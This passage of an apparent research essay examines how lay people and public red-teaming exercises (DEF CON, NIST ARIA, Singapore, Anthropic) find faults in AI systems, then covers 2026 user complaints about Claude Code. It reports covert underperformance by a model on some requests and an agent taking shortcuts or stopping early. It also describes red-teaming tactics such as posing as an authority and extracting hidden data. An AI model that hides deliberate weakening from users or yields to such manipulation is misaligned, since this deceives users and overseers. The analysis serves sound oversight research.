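Most participants (18) also mentioned folk theories about the algorithm. Eight thought that it tailored its results to each user, six that it was neutral and reflected its data, and four that Google chose what to show on purpose. Each theory suggests a different next step. Someone who believes in tailoring would want to repeat the search on another person's account, while someone who thinks the results reflect the world may see nothing to test. One participant said that if all firefighters were white men, a search should show that. DeVos and colleagues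 did not count how many faults people with each theory found.

Beliefs also affected what people noticed. Looking at results for "beautiful woman", one participant concluded that every race was represented, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. Sometimes participants expected a bias, searched for it and decided it was there on little or no evidence. DeVos and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias. But people sometimes changed their minds. One expected a search for cooks to favour women, but decided after looking at the pictures that they fitted no stereotype.

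The choice of testers matters if people's experience guides where they look for faults. DeVos and colleagues deliberately recruited people from marginalised groups, but their sample had twice as many women as men, and nobody who volunteered described themselves as very conservative. Faults that mainly affect men or conservatives were probably less likely to appear in the diaries.

### A lesson that redirected the search

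A workshop with teenagers came closest to testing whether new ideas change what faults people find. In *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked 17 people aged 13 to 17 to "break" an image generator, Google Images and the suggestions in Google's search bar. Breaking a system meant getting it to produce something they thought was wrong or harmful, or disagreed with. The teenagers then had a 15-minute lesson about bias in AI, with examples such as an image search for "secretary" that showed mostly white women. They tried again after the lesson, for about half as long as the first time.

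| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs about identity, such as race, gender or occupation | 11% | 48% |
| Inputs that checked a fact | 17% | 5% |
| Problems noted: harmful bias | 35% | 70% |
| Problems noted: misinformation | 40% | 23% |
| Problems noted: technical limitations, such as illegible text | 22% | 6% |

The smallest whole numbers that fit the published percentages are 114 inputs and 110 problems before the lesson, and 64 inputs and 66 problems after it. If those are the real numbers, the teenagers noted about one problem per input both times. After the lesson, they noted more cases of bias (46, up from 38) in half the time, but far fewer cases of misinformation (15, down from 44). The lesson seems to have shifted their search from misinformation to bias without making it more productive.

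The workshop had no control group, so part of the change may have come from practice or from a wish to do what the lesson suggested. The lesson mainly taught what harm to look for and did not replace one theory of how the systems work with another, so the effect of a folk theory could be smaller. A difference between the workshop's two groups is weak evidence for the main result. In one group, nobody mentioned bias in the opening discussion, and none of the first-round inputs concerned identity. In the other, a girl recalled seeing biased pictures of chief executives months earlier, and 23% of the first-round inputs concerned identity.

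The teenagers' knowledge helped them spot faults as well as provoke them. A girl who crocheted saw that a generated garment had no recognisable stitches. Another, who knew a lot about sharks, saw that the generator had drawn the wrong species.

At the end of the workshop, the teenagers used a tool that showed the pictures from two prompts side by side, and wrote reports on what they found. Solyst and colleagues agreed that harm was present in 19 of the 20 reports. This suggests that the teenagers raised few false alarms, but it does not show how many faults they missed. All the reports concerned identity, the subject of the lesson, which Solyst and colleagues had designed themselves.

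None of these researchers measured testers' folk theories and then counted the faults each group found. The claim that folk theories change which faults people find is therefore inferred from what people said while searching and from the shift after the teenagers' lesson. To test it, researchers could build known faults into a chatbot, ask testers beforehand what they expect it to do, give everyone the same time, and count the faults each tester finds. They would also need to assign testers at random to be taught one theory or another, because people who already hold different theories probably differ in other ways.

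### Comparing outputs and filling in a form

If people overlook faults because each output seems reasonable by itself, showing them two at once may help. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that does this for Stable Diffusion, an image generator. In the study, 45 students used the site for 40 minutes and could keep using its discussion forum for three weeks. They wrote 164 reports, 74% of which compared the results of different prompts. One student from Pakistan saw nothing wrong with the pictures for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people", which were of much better quality.

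Deng and colleagues could not measure how many more faults the comparison feature helped people find, because they did not give other students a version without it. The history of earlier prompts seems to have helped in a similar way. Several students said they noticed a harm only when they looked back at pictures they had already seen.

The website also offered examples of biased pictures from earlier expert audits. Students who opened more examples submitted more reports for each prompt they tried (a strong correlation of 0.77), but the extra reports were often variations on the examples. One student looked at an example about professional and unprofessional hairstyles and immediately reported on professional and unprofessional head shots. Examples can therefore increase the number of reports without adding many new kinds of fault.

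Deng and colleagues tried to counter this by showing students which subjects others had neglected. Twelve of the 45 students said this encouraged them to look at those subjects, and one began searching for harms to disabled people as a result. Even so, 69% of the tags for affected groups were race or gender, and more than half of the tags for types of harm were stereotyping. Nobody combined disability with education, or age with sexual orientation.

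The report form asked students what they had observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if somebody fixed the problem. The last question was mainly meant to bring out what the person objected to. In earlier trials, people had often sensed that something was wrong with a picture but couldn't explain it. Most of the students (31) said the form helped them put their thoughts into words, and the ten industry practitioners who reviewed the reports found them useful. Dozens of reports were still hard to interpret.

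Other people then checked the reports, which created another way for faults to be missed. On average, 80% of the checkers understood why the student found the pictures harmful. In a few cases most checkers did not, although every member of the research team did. Deng and colleagues suspect that few of the checkers belonged to the same groups as these students. A majority vote would discard the faults that only a few people can recognise.

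### From pictures to chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from image search, image generators and older algorithms, and some of it applies to chatbots better than the rest. People who test a chatbot presumably also draw on their own lives, copy each other's ideas and recognise faults in subjects they know, since none of this depends on pictures.

Users might not be as successful at finding faults in a chatbot as in an image search. An image search shows dozens of results at once, so users can immediately see a pattern such as a page of white faces. A chatbot usually gives one reply, so users have to ask many times and remember the answers to see a pattern. An invented fact in a reply can also be much harder to recognise than a picture of the wrong kind of shark.

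Shen and colleagues distinguish faults that a single instance can establish from faults that require a comparison. When Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, one photograph was enough to show the fault. A researcher who saw an advertisement about arrest records next to her own name had to search for many names to find out whether such ads appeared more often with names common among Black people. Chatbots have faults of both kinds. A reply that tells a child how to buy vapes is a fault by itself, but a tendency to give women more cautious career advice than men shows up only across many replies.

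Unequal treatment is harder to find in a chatbot because its replies are sampled at random. The users who tested Booking.com's scores could expect the same marks to give the same result each time. If a chatbot advises people to ask for a raise in half of its replies, whatever their name, someone who asks once as Anna and once as Adam will get different advice half the time. In a quarter of such tests, only Adam will be advised to ask for a raise, and a user who expects sexism may take this for proof. If the chatbot really did encourage Adam 70% of the time and Anna 50%, a tester would need about 90 replies for each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A side-by-side tool for chatbots would therefore have to show many replies to each prompt.

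### Telling people where to look

One way to keep testers from all searching in the same places is to assign each of them an area. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked for Google DeepMind, tried this on a Google language model in *STAR*. Their 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations. For each conversation, a computer assembled instructions from up to five parts: the safety rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester had picked beforehand, and, for some rules, a demographic group to target. One tester might have to get the model to produce a stereotype about Asian women while posing as someone looking for entertainment.

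The model was more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about some groups of non-white women, although it showed no significant difference between races or between genders alone. Assigning combinations of race and gender revealed this pattern, which comparing single categories would have missed. Testers choosing freely might not have collected enough conversations about each combination to see it.

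Testers who targeted their own demographic group were no better at getting the model to break a rule than testers who targeted another group. But background did affect how annotators judged the conversations afterwards. In the tests for hate speech, annotators from the targeted group thought the model had broken the rule 50% of the time, compared with 41% for other annotators. For stereotypes, the difference was too small to be significant.

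Weidinger and colleagues also compared their conversations with those from two exercises that gave testers more freedom, one by Anthropic and one at the hacking conference DEF CON. They sorted these conversations, along with others in which real users had flagged a reply as undesirable, into 20 clusters by subject. The freer exercises concentrated on subjects such as help with crimes and the release of personal data, although their organisers had not singled these out, and they covered no broader a range than the exercise with detailed instructions. The comparison is rough because the exercises tested different models and the sorting may have picked up differences in style as well as subject.

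None of the three exercises matched the conversations that real users flagged. The largest cluster of flagged conversations, 30% of them, concerned advice and recommendations. Only 1.3% of the assigned conversations fell into that cluster, as did about 0.5% of those from each of the freer exercises. Another 13% of the flagged conversations concerned software or image analysis, and none of the assigned conversations did. Part of the gap is reasonable, because the testers were trying to break safety rules, while a user may flag a reply merely because it is useless. The testers also could not upload documents, as users of many chatbots can.

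Assigning areas therefore shifts the problem of shared beliefs from the testers to the people who write the list, because a fault outside every assigned area is unlikely to be found, however many people take part. Weidinger and colleagues also warn that detailed instructions can keep specialists from using what they know, and suggest that specialists treat the instructions as a starting point. The formula supports leaving some testers free to choose where they look. Once 80 testers have almost certainly found the faults on the list, the other 20 will do more good by looking elsewhere, provided that they don't all look in the same place.

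## Public red-teaming exercises and what they found

Since 2022, the organisers of several public red-teaming exercises have published their results. These show where large groups of outsiders looked for faults and how far the instructions and rewards determined where they looked.

### Anthropic's paid attackers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an early exercise at Anthropic. The company hired 324 people in the United States, most of them through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and asked them to "make the AI behave badly" in conversations on subjects of their choice. After each message, they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Because the model's replies vary, this gave them two chances to catch a fault. At the end of each conversation, they rated their success from 0 to 4. They made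 38,961 attacks and reported success in about 35% of them.

That percentage is based on the attackers' own opinions. When three other people rated 1,000 of the conversations, the ratings agreed poorly, at 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised the agreement only to 0.49.

The workers most often tried to elicit discrimination, hate speech and violence. Among the models Anthropic had trained with human feedback, it was harder to get harmful replies from the larger ones. Another type of system generated 16 replies and showed only the two that a second model scored as least harmful. It was the most resistant at every size, but often because its replies were evasive. An exercise that counts only harmful replies will therefore give a good score to a chatbot that avoids every question.

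The crowd workers also never asked the models to write harmful computer code, although the training data included code. Ganguli and colleagues could have suggested it in the instructions but wanted to leave room for creativity. In their own informal tests, the researchers found successful kinds of attack that were missing from the workers' data.

The number of attacks makes the search look wider than it was. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them. Pay depended on how many conversations a worker finished, so some workers sent the same request repeatedly with a word or two changed. The coverage formula assumes that attempts are independent, which these near-identical requests were not.

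### Twenty-one tasks in 50 minutes

The exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023 was much larger. The non-profits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI ran it with AI Village, a group at the conference. Eight companies supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations.

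*Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. The tasks included getting a model to make an arithmetic mistake, invent a landmark or reveal a hidden credit card number. Contestants submitted 6,384 conversations that they thought had succeeded, and graders accepted 2,702 of them, or 42%. The three contestants with the most points each won a graphics processor worth $4,500.

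Contestants chose some tasks far more often than others. They held 2,350 conversations about the hidden card number and 1,668 about arithmetic, but only 275 about false information on citizens' rights. The least popular task, with 191 conversations, was to show that a model treated a minority group inconsistently because it was overcorrecting for bias. That task required a second answer about the majority group for comparison, whereas a leaked card number is obvious at once. With 50 minutes and a prize to win, contestants had good reason to choose tasks where they could succeed quickly, though the order of the list or the points on offer may also have affected their choices.

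The wording of the tasks also limited which faults people looked for. Five tasks accepted only falsehoods that a grader could check on Wikipedia. This made grading practical but excluded errors such as a wrong closing time for a local clinic. No task concerned information carried over from an earlier chat, so nobody had a reason to check whether a deleted conversation could reappear.

The results also mix different kinds of product. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reprints parts of the organisers' final report. According to that report, some companies supplied research models that had little safety training, while others added safety layers around the model. The conversations were not labelled by company, so one participant might have succeeded by getting past a safety layer and another against a model that had none.

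The report found, somewhat reassuringly, that the models did not push users who wrote aggressively towards more extreme views. Their replies were mostly about as harmful as what the user had written, which can still reinforce the user's opinions, and in a few cases they calmed the conversation down.

### Persuading a chatbot by accident

The organisers' most useful finding for lay oversight was that the most successful strategies were hard to distinguish from ordinary attempts to get a good answer. A contestant who sounded like an authority on a subject could get a model to agree with something false. Hackers call this social engineering when they do it to people, for instance by posing as a manager on the telephone. But ordinary users also mention their preferences, background and existing beliefs, so "innocent actors may accidentally socially engineer the model", according to OODA Loop's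 reprint.

A mother who believes that antibiotics cure colds might mention that they worked last time before asking what to give her son. Her remark becomes part of the context and makes the model more likely to agree with her. The model receives much the same text whether she wrote it sincerely or a hacker wrote it as a trick, so the hacker's success is evidence that she could get a similar reply.

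The DEF CON contestants were knowingly trying to produce errors, and the organisers inferred from their successes the risk to users who aren't trying to. The results therefore don't show how often those users encounter errors. Measuring that would require studying people who ask questions as they normally would.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot wrongly recommends antibiotics in 2% of replies to a neutral question, and in 30% of replies when the user has already expressed faith in antibiotics. If 40% of real users express that faith and the rest ask neutrally, the overall error rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 2%, or 13.2%. A doctor who always asks neutrally would estimate the rate at 2%, while a hacker who always pretends to be certain that antibiotics work would estimate it at 30%. A representative group of ordinary users, asking in their own words, would get an estimate close to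 13.2%.

A false belief about how chatbots work can help a tester find errors. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database has no reason to word a question neutrally, since the stored answer would be the same either way. Their questions will therefore resemble those of the many other people who share this belief. A tester who knows that chatbots tend to agree with people may avoid leading questions and so miss the errors those questions cause.

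However, the same person is poorly placed to notice the error. The mother is unlikely to report a reply that confirms what she already thought. A good test of this fault would have people like her write the questions and someone with medical training check the replies. At DEF CON, one person usually had to do both before the graders saw the submission.

Rumman Chowdhury, who leads Humane Intelligence and helped organise the event, told CyberScoop that it was meant to address how the technology interacts with people. According to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*, Chowdhury concluded that chatbots which confirm users' misconceptions are a bigger concern than elaborate tricks. That seems right for most of the public, who will never attempt one. The models date from 2023, so new tests would be needed to show how readily today's chatbots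 defer to a confident user.

### Attackers and ordinary users side by side

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, included both kinds of tester in a pilot of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. A NIST official told GovCIO Media that human testers can reveal effects nobody knew about in advance (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

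Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, report that 457 people enrolled for the online red-teaming in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the United States could join. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application had to handle at least one of three scenarios: discussing television series without giving away the plot, planning meals around a person's diet, and giving travel advice.

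These harmless subjects stood in for more serious ones. A plot spoiler represented private or dangerous information, a recipe with the wrong ingredients represented failures to adapt to a person, and an invented landmark represented confident falsehoods. NIST (2025) counted it as a violation if an application released something it should withhold or withheld something it should release, so an evasive chatbot like the one in Anthropic's study would have failed.

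NIST told the red-teamers to break the applications' rules. It told the field testers to imagine they wanted to learn about a series, plan a meal or organise a trip, and to continue until they had what they needed. Annotators then read 508 of the conversations. When asked whether an application had broken a rule, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. Faults were often hard to recognise, even for annotators with written rules and time to read.

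NIST combined the annotators' judgments with the testers' questionnaire answers into a risk score from 0 to 10. One television application scored 4.29 in ordinary use by field testers and 3.55 in red-teaming. Ordinary use scored higher because the field testers gave the application middling marks for being helpful, complete and satisfying. Their answers about spoilers produced a risk score of zero, and annotators rated the red-teaming conversations as slightly riskier (3.75, against 3.58 for ordinary use). The higher total therefore does not show that ordinary users ran into more spoilers than people trying to extract them.

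The red-teamers answered different questions, such as how many of their attacks had worked, so the totals cannot show which group found more. In NIST's examples for meals and travel, red-teaming scored higher. The television case does show that the two groups had different complaints, since someone trying to extract a spoiler has little reason to care whether the application is useful.

### Experts on culture, beginners at testing

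Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence ran an exercise on stereotypes in Asian languages and cultures, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025). In November 2024, 54 specialists from nine countries attended, from fields such as linguistics and sociology. Another 308 people from seven countries took part online in December. Participants tested four code-named models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, in English and in a language of their own region.

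To decide what to look for, the specialists started from the categories in a standard American bias test, and each country's group chose the ones that mattered most in that country. The Indian group added caste, which the American test did not include. The Vietnamese group pointed out that age prejudice in Vietnam tends to favour the old over the young.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) told participants in its red-teaming exercise to write as ordinary users would and to avoid hacking techniques. In the half-day event in Singapore, they still flagged 2,209 replies, and annotators accepted 1,335 of these as biased. Questions about good qualities, such as wealth or beauty, often drew stereotyped replies.

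One Thai example closely resembles the DEF CON finding. A tester told the model that a Thai idiom was an insulting description of stubborn older women, and the model repeated this false meaning. People actually use the idiom for someone who has become shrewd through experience. An annotator who didn't know Thai could not have seen the mistake.

Most of the accepted replies (86.1%) came after a single message. But IMDA wanted short examples for building automatic tests, so a success earned three points if it took one message, two points for two messages and one point for three. This gave testers an incentive to submit short conversations. One ordinary-looking message can be enough to produce a biased reply, but the figure doesn't measure how often bias appears in everyday use or how much would emerge in a longer conversation.

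Annotators accepted 67% of the replies that testers flagged in regional languages and 49% of those flagged in English, which IMDA treats as a tentative sign that safeguards are weaker outside English. These percentages cover only flagged replies, so they don't measure how often the models gave biased replies. A stricter standard for English could also produce the gap, because staff affiliated with IMDA judged the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the rest.

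Some questions forced the model to choose between two groups. IMDA suspected that the models might have picked whichever group came first, and suggested asking again with the order reversed. Twitter users took the same precaution when they swapped the faces in a picture. Other cases were hard to judge. When a man from the Indian state of Bihar asked where to look for a partner, a model suggested cities in Bihar. The tester flagged this as too narrow, but many people in that position would want that advice.

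### Contests for specialists

Some later exercises have required more technical skill. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that DEF CON's 2024 event focused more on procedure and less on broadly accessible tasks. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes how 495 hackers at the event submitted flaw reports on one model.

Singapore held a second challenge in January 2026. IMDA (2026) invited more than 80 people from 14 countries, with backgrounds from linguistics to cybersecurity, and gave them technical training beforehand. They had three hours to extract hidden text from seven simulated applications, first in English and then in a regional language. The first person to solve a task earned the most points. Everyone extracted at least one piece of hidden text in both languages, but only six people solved every task. The same request could work on one attempt and fail on another.

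Other contests offered more money and attracted far more attempts. The security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Participants competed for $171,800 in prizes and made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to misbehave while acting as agents, and 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). In another Gray Swan contest, which NIST helped to analyse, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to take control of agents, roughly 600 each, and succeeded at least once against each of 13 models. Results like these are useful to a company that expects determined attackers, but they are weak evidence of what a person would run into while using an agent to book a holiday.

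### How lay were the testers?

None of these groups was a sample of the public, and each differed from it in its own way.

| Exercise | Who took part | What earned pay or points | What this probably discouraged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Paid online workers in the US | Finishing conversations | Slow or difficult searches |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference visitors and 220 students | Completing set tasks within 50 minutes | Faults that need comparison, or that no task mentions |
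| ARIA red-teaming, 2024 | Adult volunteers in the US | Breaking rules in three scenarios | Faults in any other kind of use |
| Singapore, 2024 | Specialists in language and culture, plus online participants | Bias, with more points for fewer messages | Bias that builds up over a long conversation |
| Singapore, 2026 | Invited experts with technical training | Being first to extract hidden text | Every fault except leaks |

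Anthropic's crowdworkers may have been the closest to ordinary users, but about two thirds of those who answered a survey had a university degree, twice the share in the US population. At DEF CON, SeedAI tried to broaden the range of participants by flying in students from 18 states. The other participants had chosen to attend a hacking conference, and many had also chosen to queue for the challenge.

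ARIA was the exercise most open to the public. In its orientation slides, NIST told volunteers that it wanted to improve AI for "people just like you". But the organisers also specifically invited AI researchers, security professionals, software engineers and lawyers, and people who volunteer to find faults in a meal planner are probably more interested in AI than most. For a follow-up exercise at a security conference in October 2024, Kennedy and colleagues chose the red team from the 30 people with the highest scores. This is a sensible way to find skilled attackers, but as the group becomes more skilled, its conversations become less like ordinary use.

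The linguists and sociologists in Singapore's first exercise were experts in their subjects, but IMDA did not expect them to know how to evaluate a language model, so it trained them. Some other participants already had a background in the technology. Japan's six included people from a national research centre for language models and from the country's AI Safety Institute, according to the University of Tokyo (2024).

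Researchers can still only infer how participants' folk theories affected these results, but the exercises collected material that could help. Anthropic's workers typed a short plan before each attack, and Ganguli and colleagues used these plans to score how harmful the intention was. NIST asked its red-teamers to describe their strategy in their own words. Researchers could sort such descriptions by the theory behind them and compare the faults that each group found.

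### Is it security theater?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that when companies and governments present red-teaming as an answer to every risk, it comes close to security theater, which makes people feel safer without making them much safer. A 2023 US presidential order mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition did not specify who should do the testing, which faults they should look for or what should happen afterwards.

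One study examined six red-teaming exercises, including Anthropic's and DEF CON's. Crowds with little time tended to focus on risks that were easy to demonstrate, so harder ones may have gone untested. Only half of the exercises led to published, specific examples of harmful behaviour. Companies often gave few details of their repairs, so it was hard to tell whether they had fixed the faults. Every exercise found problems, but none led to a decision not to release a model.

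The last point is a hard standard for a public event to meet, because its organisers have no say over a release. But their lack of power also strengthens the objection, since a company can take credit for submitting its model to public testing and remain free to ignore the results. Feffer and colleagues see a dilemma, because a company's own staff have reasons not to recommend stopping a release, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to stop it.

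They found that in all six cases red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but they object to treating the exercise as proof of safety. The evidence from DEF CON supports their objection, because a model that kept its card number secret there had passed a test of only one task, carried out by people in a hurry.

The organisers of public exercises mostly defend them by pointing to weaknesses in testing inside companies. Kennedy and colleagues agree that red-teaming is no "silver bullet", but argue that company testers may know too much about the system, may come from similar backgrounds, and tend to work from the company's list of harms instead of one that users would write. Public testers know the places where people will use the product. Government-backed exercises can also help small companies that cannot afford a red team.

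*Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds another purpose, making participants more aware of how these systems might fail and putting their communities' concerns first. An exercise could achieve this even if a company fixed nothing, though the faults would still affect people.

The best evidence for the organisers' case is the Singapore workshop, where participants added caste to a list that lacked it. Evidence that the public finds more faults than company staff is much weaker. The closest comparison is Anthropic's informal testing, in which employees found kinds of attack that 324 paid workers had missed. Those employees knew the models well, so their success fits the idea that technical knowledge helps people attack a system, but it does not show that they would have found the faults that matter to other users, such as a farmer in Bihar.

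Professional red-teaming still tends to focus on attackers. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or use collections of test prompts. They found that how these people thought about risk led them to overlook the context of use, the kind of interaction and the particular user. It would be easy to leave the mother with the antibiotics out of such a collection, because she isn't attacking the model.

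Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd open-ended instructions and more time, and having it work with specialists who can judge the results. None of their six cases used this arrangement. It would reduce the pressure to go for easy successes, but it would be expensive. IMDA found judging the replies the hardest part of its exercise, because it had to find people who knew each language and culture, train them and check their work. Some of these judges struggled to finish in time, and an open-ended exercise would give them more replies on a wider range of subjects.

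## User complaints and ratings as fault detectors

People use chatbots every day and often complain when one seems to get worse. They also rate single replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After several waves of complaints, companies have published what they found, so it is possible to compare the problems users noticed with the causes they suspected.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that reads, writes and runs code on a programmer's computer. In March and April 2026, many users said it had become worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported that developers and heavy users complained of ignored instructions, inappropriate shortcuts and more mistakes on complex work. They knew far more about software than most chatbot users, but they could not see everything Anthropic had changed, so they too had to guess at the cause.

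The dates below come mostly from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* and from VentureBeat (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Anthropic lets its model Claude Opus 4.6 decide for itself how long to reason before each reply |
| 4 March | Anthropic lowers the default reasoning effort from high to medium, and users soon report that Claude Code seems less intelligent |
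| 26 March | Anthropic releases a faulty caching change, and announces that users will reach their session limits sooner at busy hours |
| 2 April | Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group of the chipmaker AMD, publishes an analysis of her session logs |
| 7 April | Anthropic raises the default again; a popular post claims that somebody has measured a 67% drop in Claude's abilities |
| 10 April | Anthropic fixes the caching fault |
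| 12 April | The firm BridgeMind posts test scores as proof that Opus 4.6 is "nerfed" |
| 16 April | Anthropic releases Opus 4.7, along with an instruction to be brief |
| 20 April | Anthropic removes the instruction |
| 23 April | Anthropic publishes the three causes and resets all subscribers' usage limits |

The popular theory was that Anthropic had secretly "nerfed" the model, a gaming term for deliberately weakening something, to save computing power. Users had some reason to think so. Anthropic said it was tightening session limits to manage growing demand and expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before. Nolan also mentions recent outages and the company's relatively few large data-centre deals. *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), an essay on the affair, added an economic argument. Laurenzo's use in March would have cost $42,121 at standard prices, but she paid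 $400 for her subscription. This shows that Anthropic had a motive to cut back, but it doesn't prove that the company did so.

Anthropic said it had lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results with much less delay. Users could switch back, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

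The caching fault was harder to detect. An agent's earlier reasoning normally stays in its context so that it can see why it made its previous edits. Anthropic also keeps a temporary copy of the processed context, called a cache, which makes the next message cheaper and faster to handle, and discards it when a session has been idle for a while. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Instead it deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the agent had less and less record of what it was doing or why. Each deletion also made the cache useless for the next request. Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast, which must have looked like further proof of rationing.

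The brevity instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. When Anthropic ran a wider set of tests during its investigation, one showed a 3% drop in performance.

### What the complaints got right

Users were right that something was wrong with Claude Code. They described an agent that forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd actions, all of which the caching fault would produce. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", but that the problems were in the harness, not the models.

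Laurenzo's log analysis was the most detailed evidence. Claude Code stores a transcript of each session on the user's computer, and her 6,852 transcripts contained 234,760 actions, such as opening or editing a file. According to Claw Times, which took its figures from The Register, the average number of times the agent read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2. A script that checked for the agent stopping too early or avoiding responsibility found no cases before 8 March, then about ten a day for the rest of the month.

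Laurenzo had Claude analyse the logs, and a commenter in the thread *Issue* found it ironic that she had relied on the tool she was complaining about. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied under the name bcherny that a recent change had hidden the model's reasoning from users and from the stored transcripts. Claude might therefore have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. This casts doubt on the report's estimate that reasoning depth had fallen by about 67%, probably the source of the popular post's figure. It does not affect the counts of file reads and early stops.

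InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported closely match the three published causes, but the dates fit less well. Much of the decline she recorded came before the caching fault began on 26 March. Her team had also been using maximum effort for some time, according to *The Claude Code Nerf*, and the lower default would not have affected sessions with that setting. The change of 9 February, which Anthropic did not include among the three causes, may explain more, because Cherny conceded that it sometimes led the model to reply without reasoning first. So Laurenzo may have found a fault that the official explanation left out, although a change in her own projects could also have affected her figures.

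### What the complaints got wrong

Users mostly blamed the wrong part of the product. Anthropic had not changed the model's weights, and the three faults did not affect the API, which other companies' programs use to access the same models.

Users' theory about the motive is harder to judge, because nobody outside Anthropic can check it. The company gave speed as its main reason for both the lower default and the caching change, but it also said it wanted people's usage limits to last longer. InfoQ quotes a commenter who suspected that speed was "a convenient excuse" for cutting costs. Users were right that Anthropic had chosen to make the agent reason less by default, but wrong that it had hidden the change. A message in the product had announced it, though many people evidently missed the message or did not connect it with the decline.

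Companies do sometimes covertly weaken their models. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, was at first designed to give weaker answers to some requests about building highly capable AI, without telling users when it did so. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company had disclosed this in the technical document published with the model. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the company changed course after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". People who had learned from the Claude Code affair two months earlier to dismiss such accusations would have been wrong to dismiss this one.

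### What the wrong theory cost

The belief that Anthropic had weakened Opus 4.6 led people to test it. BridgeMind, which runs a test of how often models make things up, reported that the model's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the earlier score came from six tasks and the later one from 30. On the six shared tasks, the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of a single invented answer.

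Even a sound test of the model would have missed a fault in the harness. Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code itself also showed normal results in early April. If it started every task in a new session, it could not have triggered the caching fault, which appeared only after an hour's pause.

Many users who suspected the harness could have tested it by trying the same task in a new session and in one that had been idle for over an hour. Willison had 11 idle sessions open when he read Anthropic's explanation, and he estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in recent ones.

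Knowing where to look also greatly reduces the number of tasks needed for a test. Suppose a fault raises the rate of failed tasks from 10% to 20%, but only in sessions that have been idle, which make up 30% of the total. Across all sessions, failures rise from 10% to 13%. A user would need about 1,800 tasks from before the change and 1,800 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Someone who compared only idle sessions would need about 200 from each period.

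Nobody has measured how much time the theory wasted. One developer who replied to Cherny lost perhaps a day's work before learning of the lower default effort setting, and had no terrible sessions after raising it to maximum. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, also set it to maximum but found that the agent was still sloppy and forgot instructions. A user in his position could easily take the failure of the company's suggested remedy as evidence that the model itself was worse.

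The theory probably did little to delay the repairs. Anthropic began investigating the reports in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual complaints. Some employees were using a different version from the public, and two unrelated experiments hid the caching fault from its engineers, who took more than a week to find it. The company thanked users who had sent feedback from inside the product or posted specific examples that its staff could reproduce, and such reports are useful whatever their authors believe about the cause.

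Suspicion may even have helped by keeping people angry enough to complain. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions a rival theory, that users had grown used to a tool that once seemed magical and now noticed its flaws. Users who accepted this theory would have had no fault to report. But the suspicion continued after the repairs. Fortune (2026) reports that users felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses, and one who welcomed the explanation still doubted that it covered everything.

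### The Claude faults of 2025

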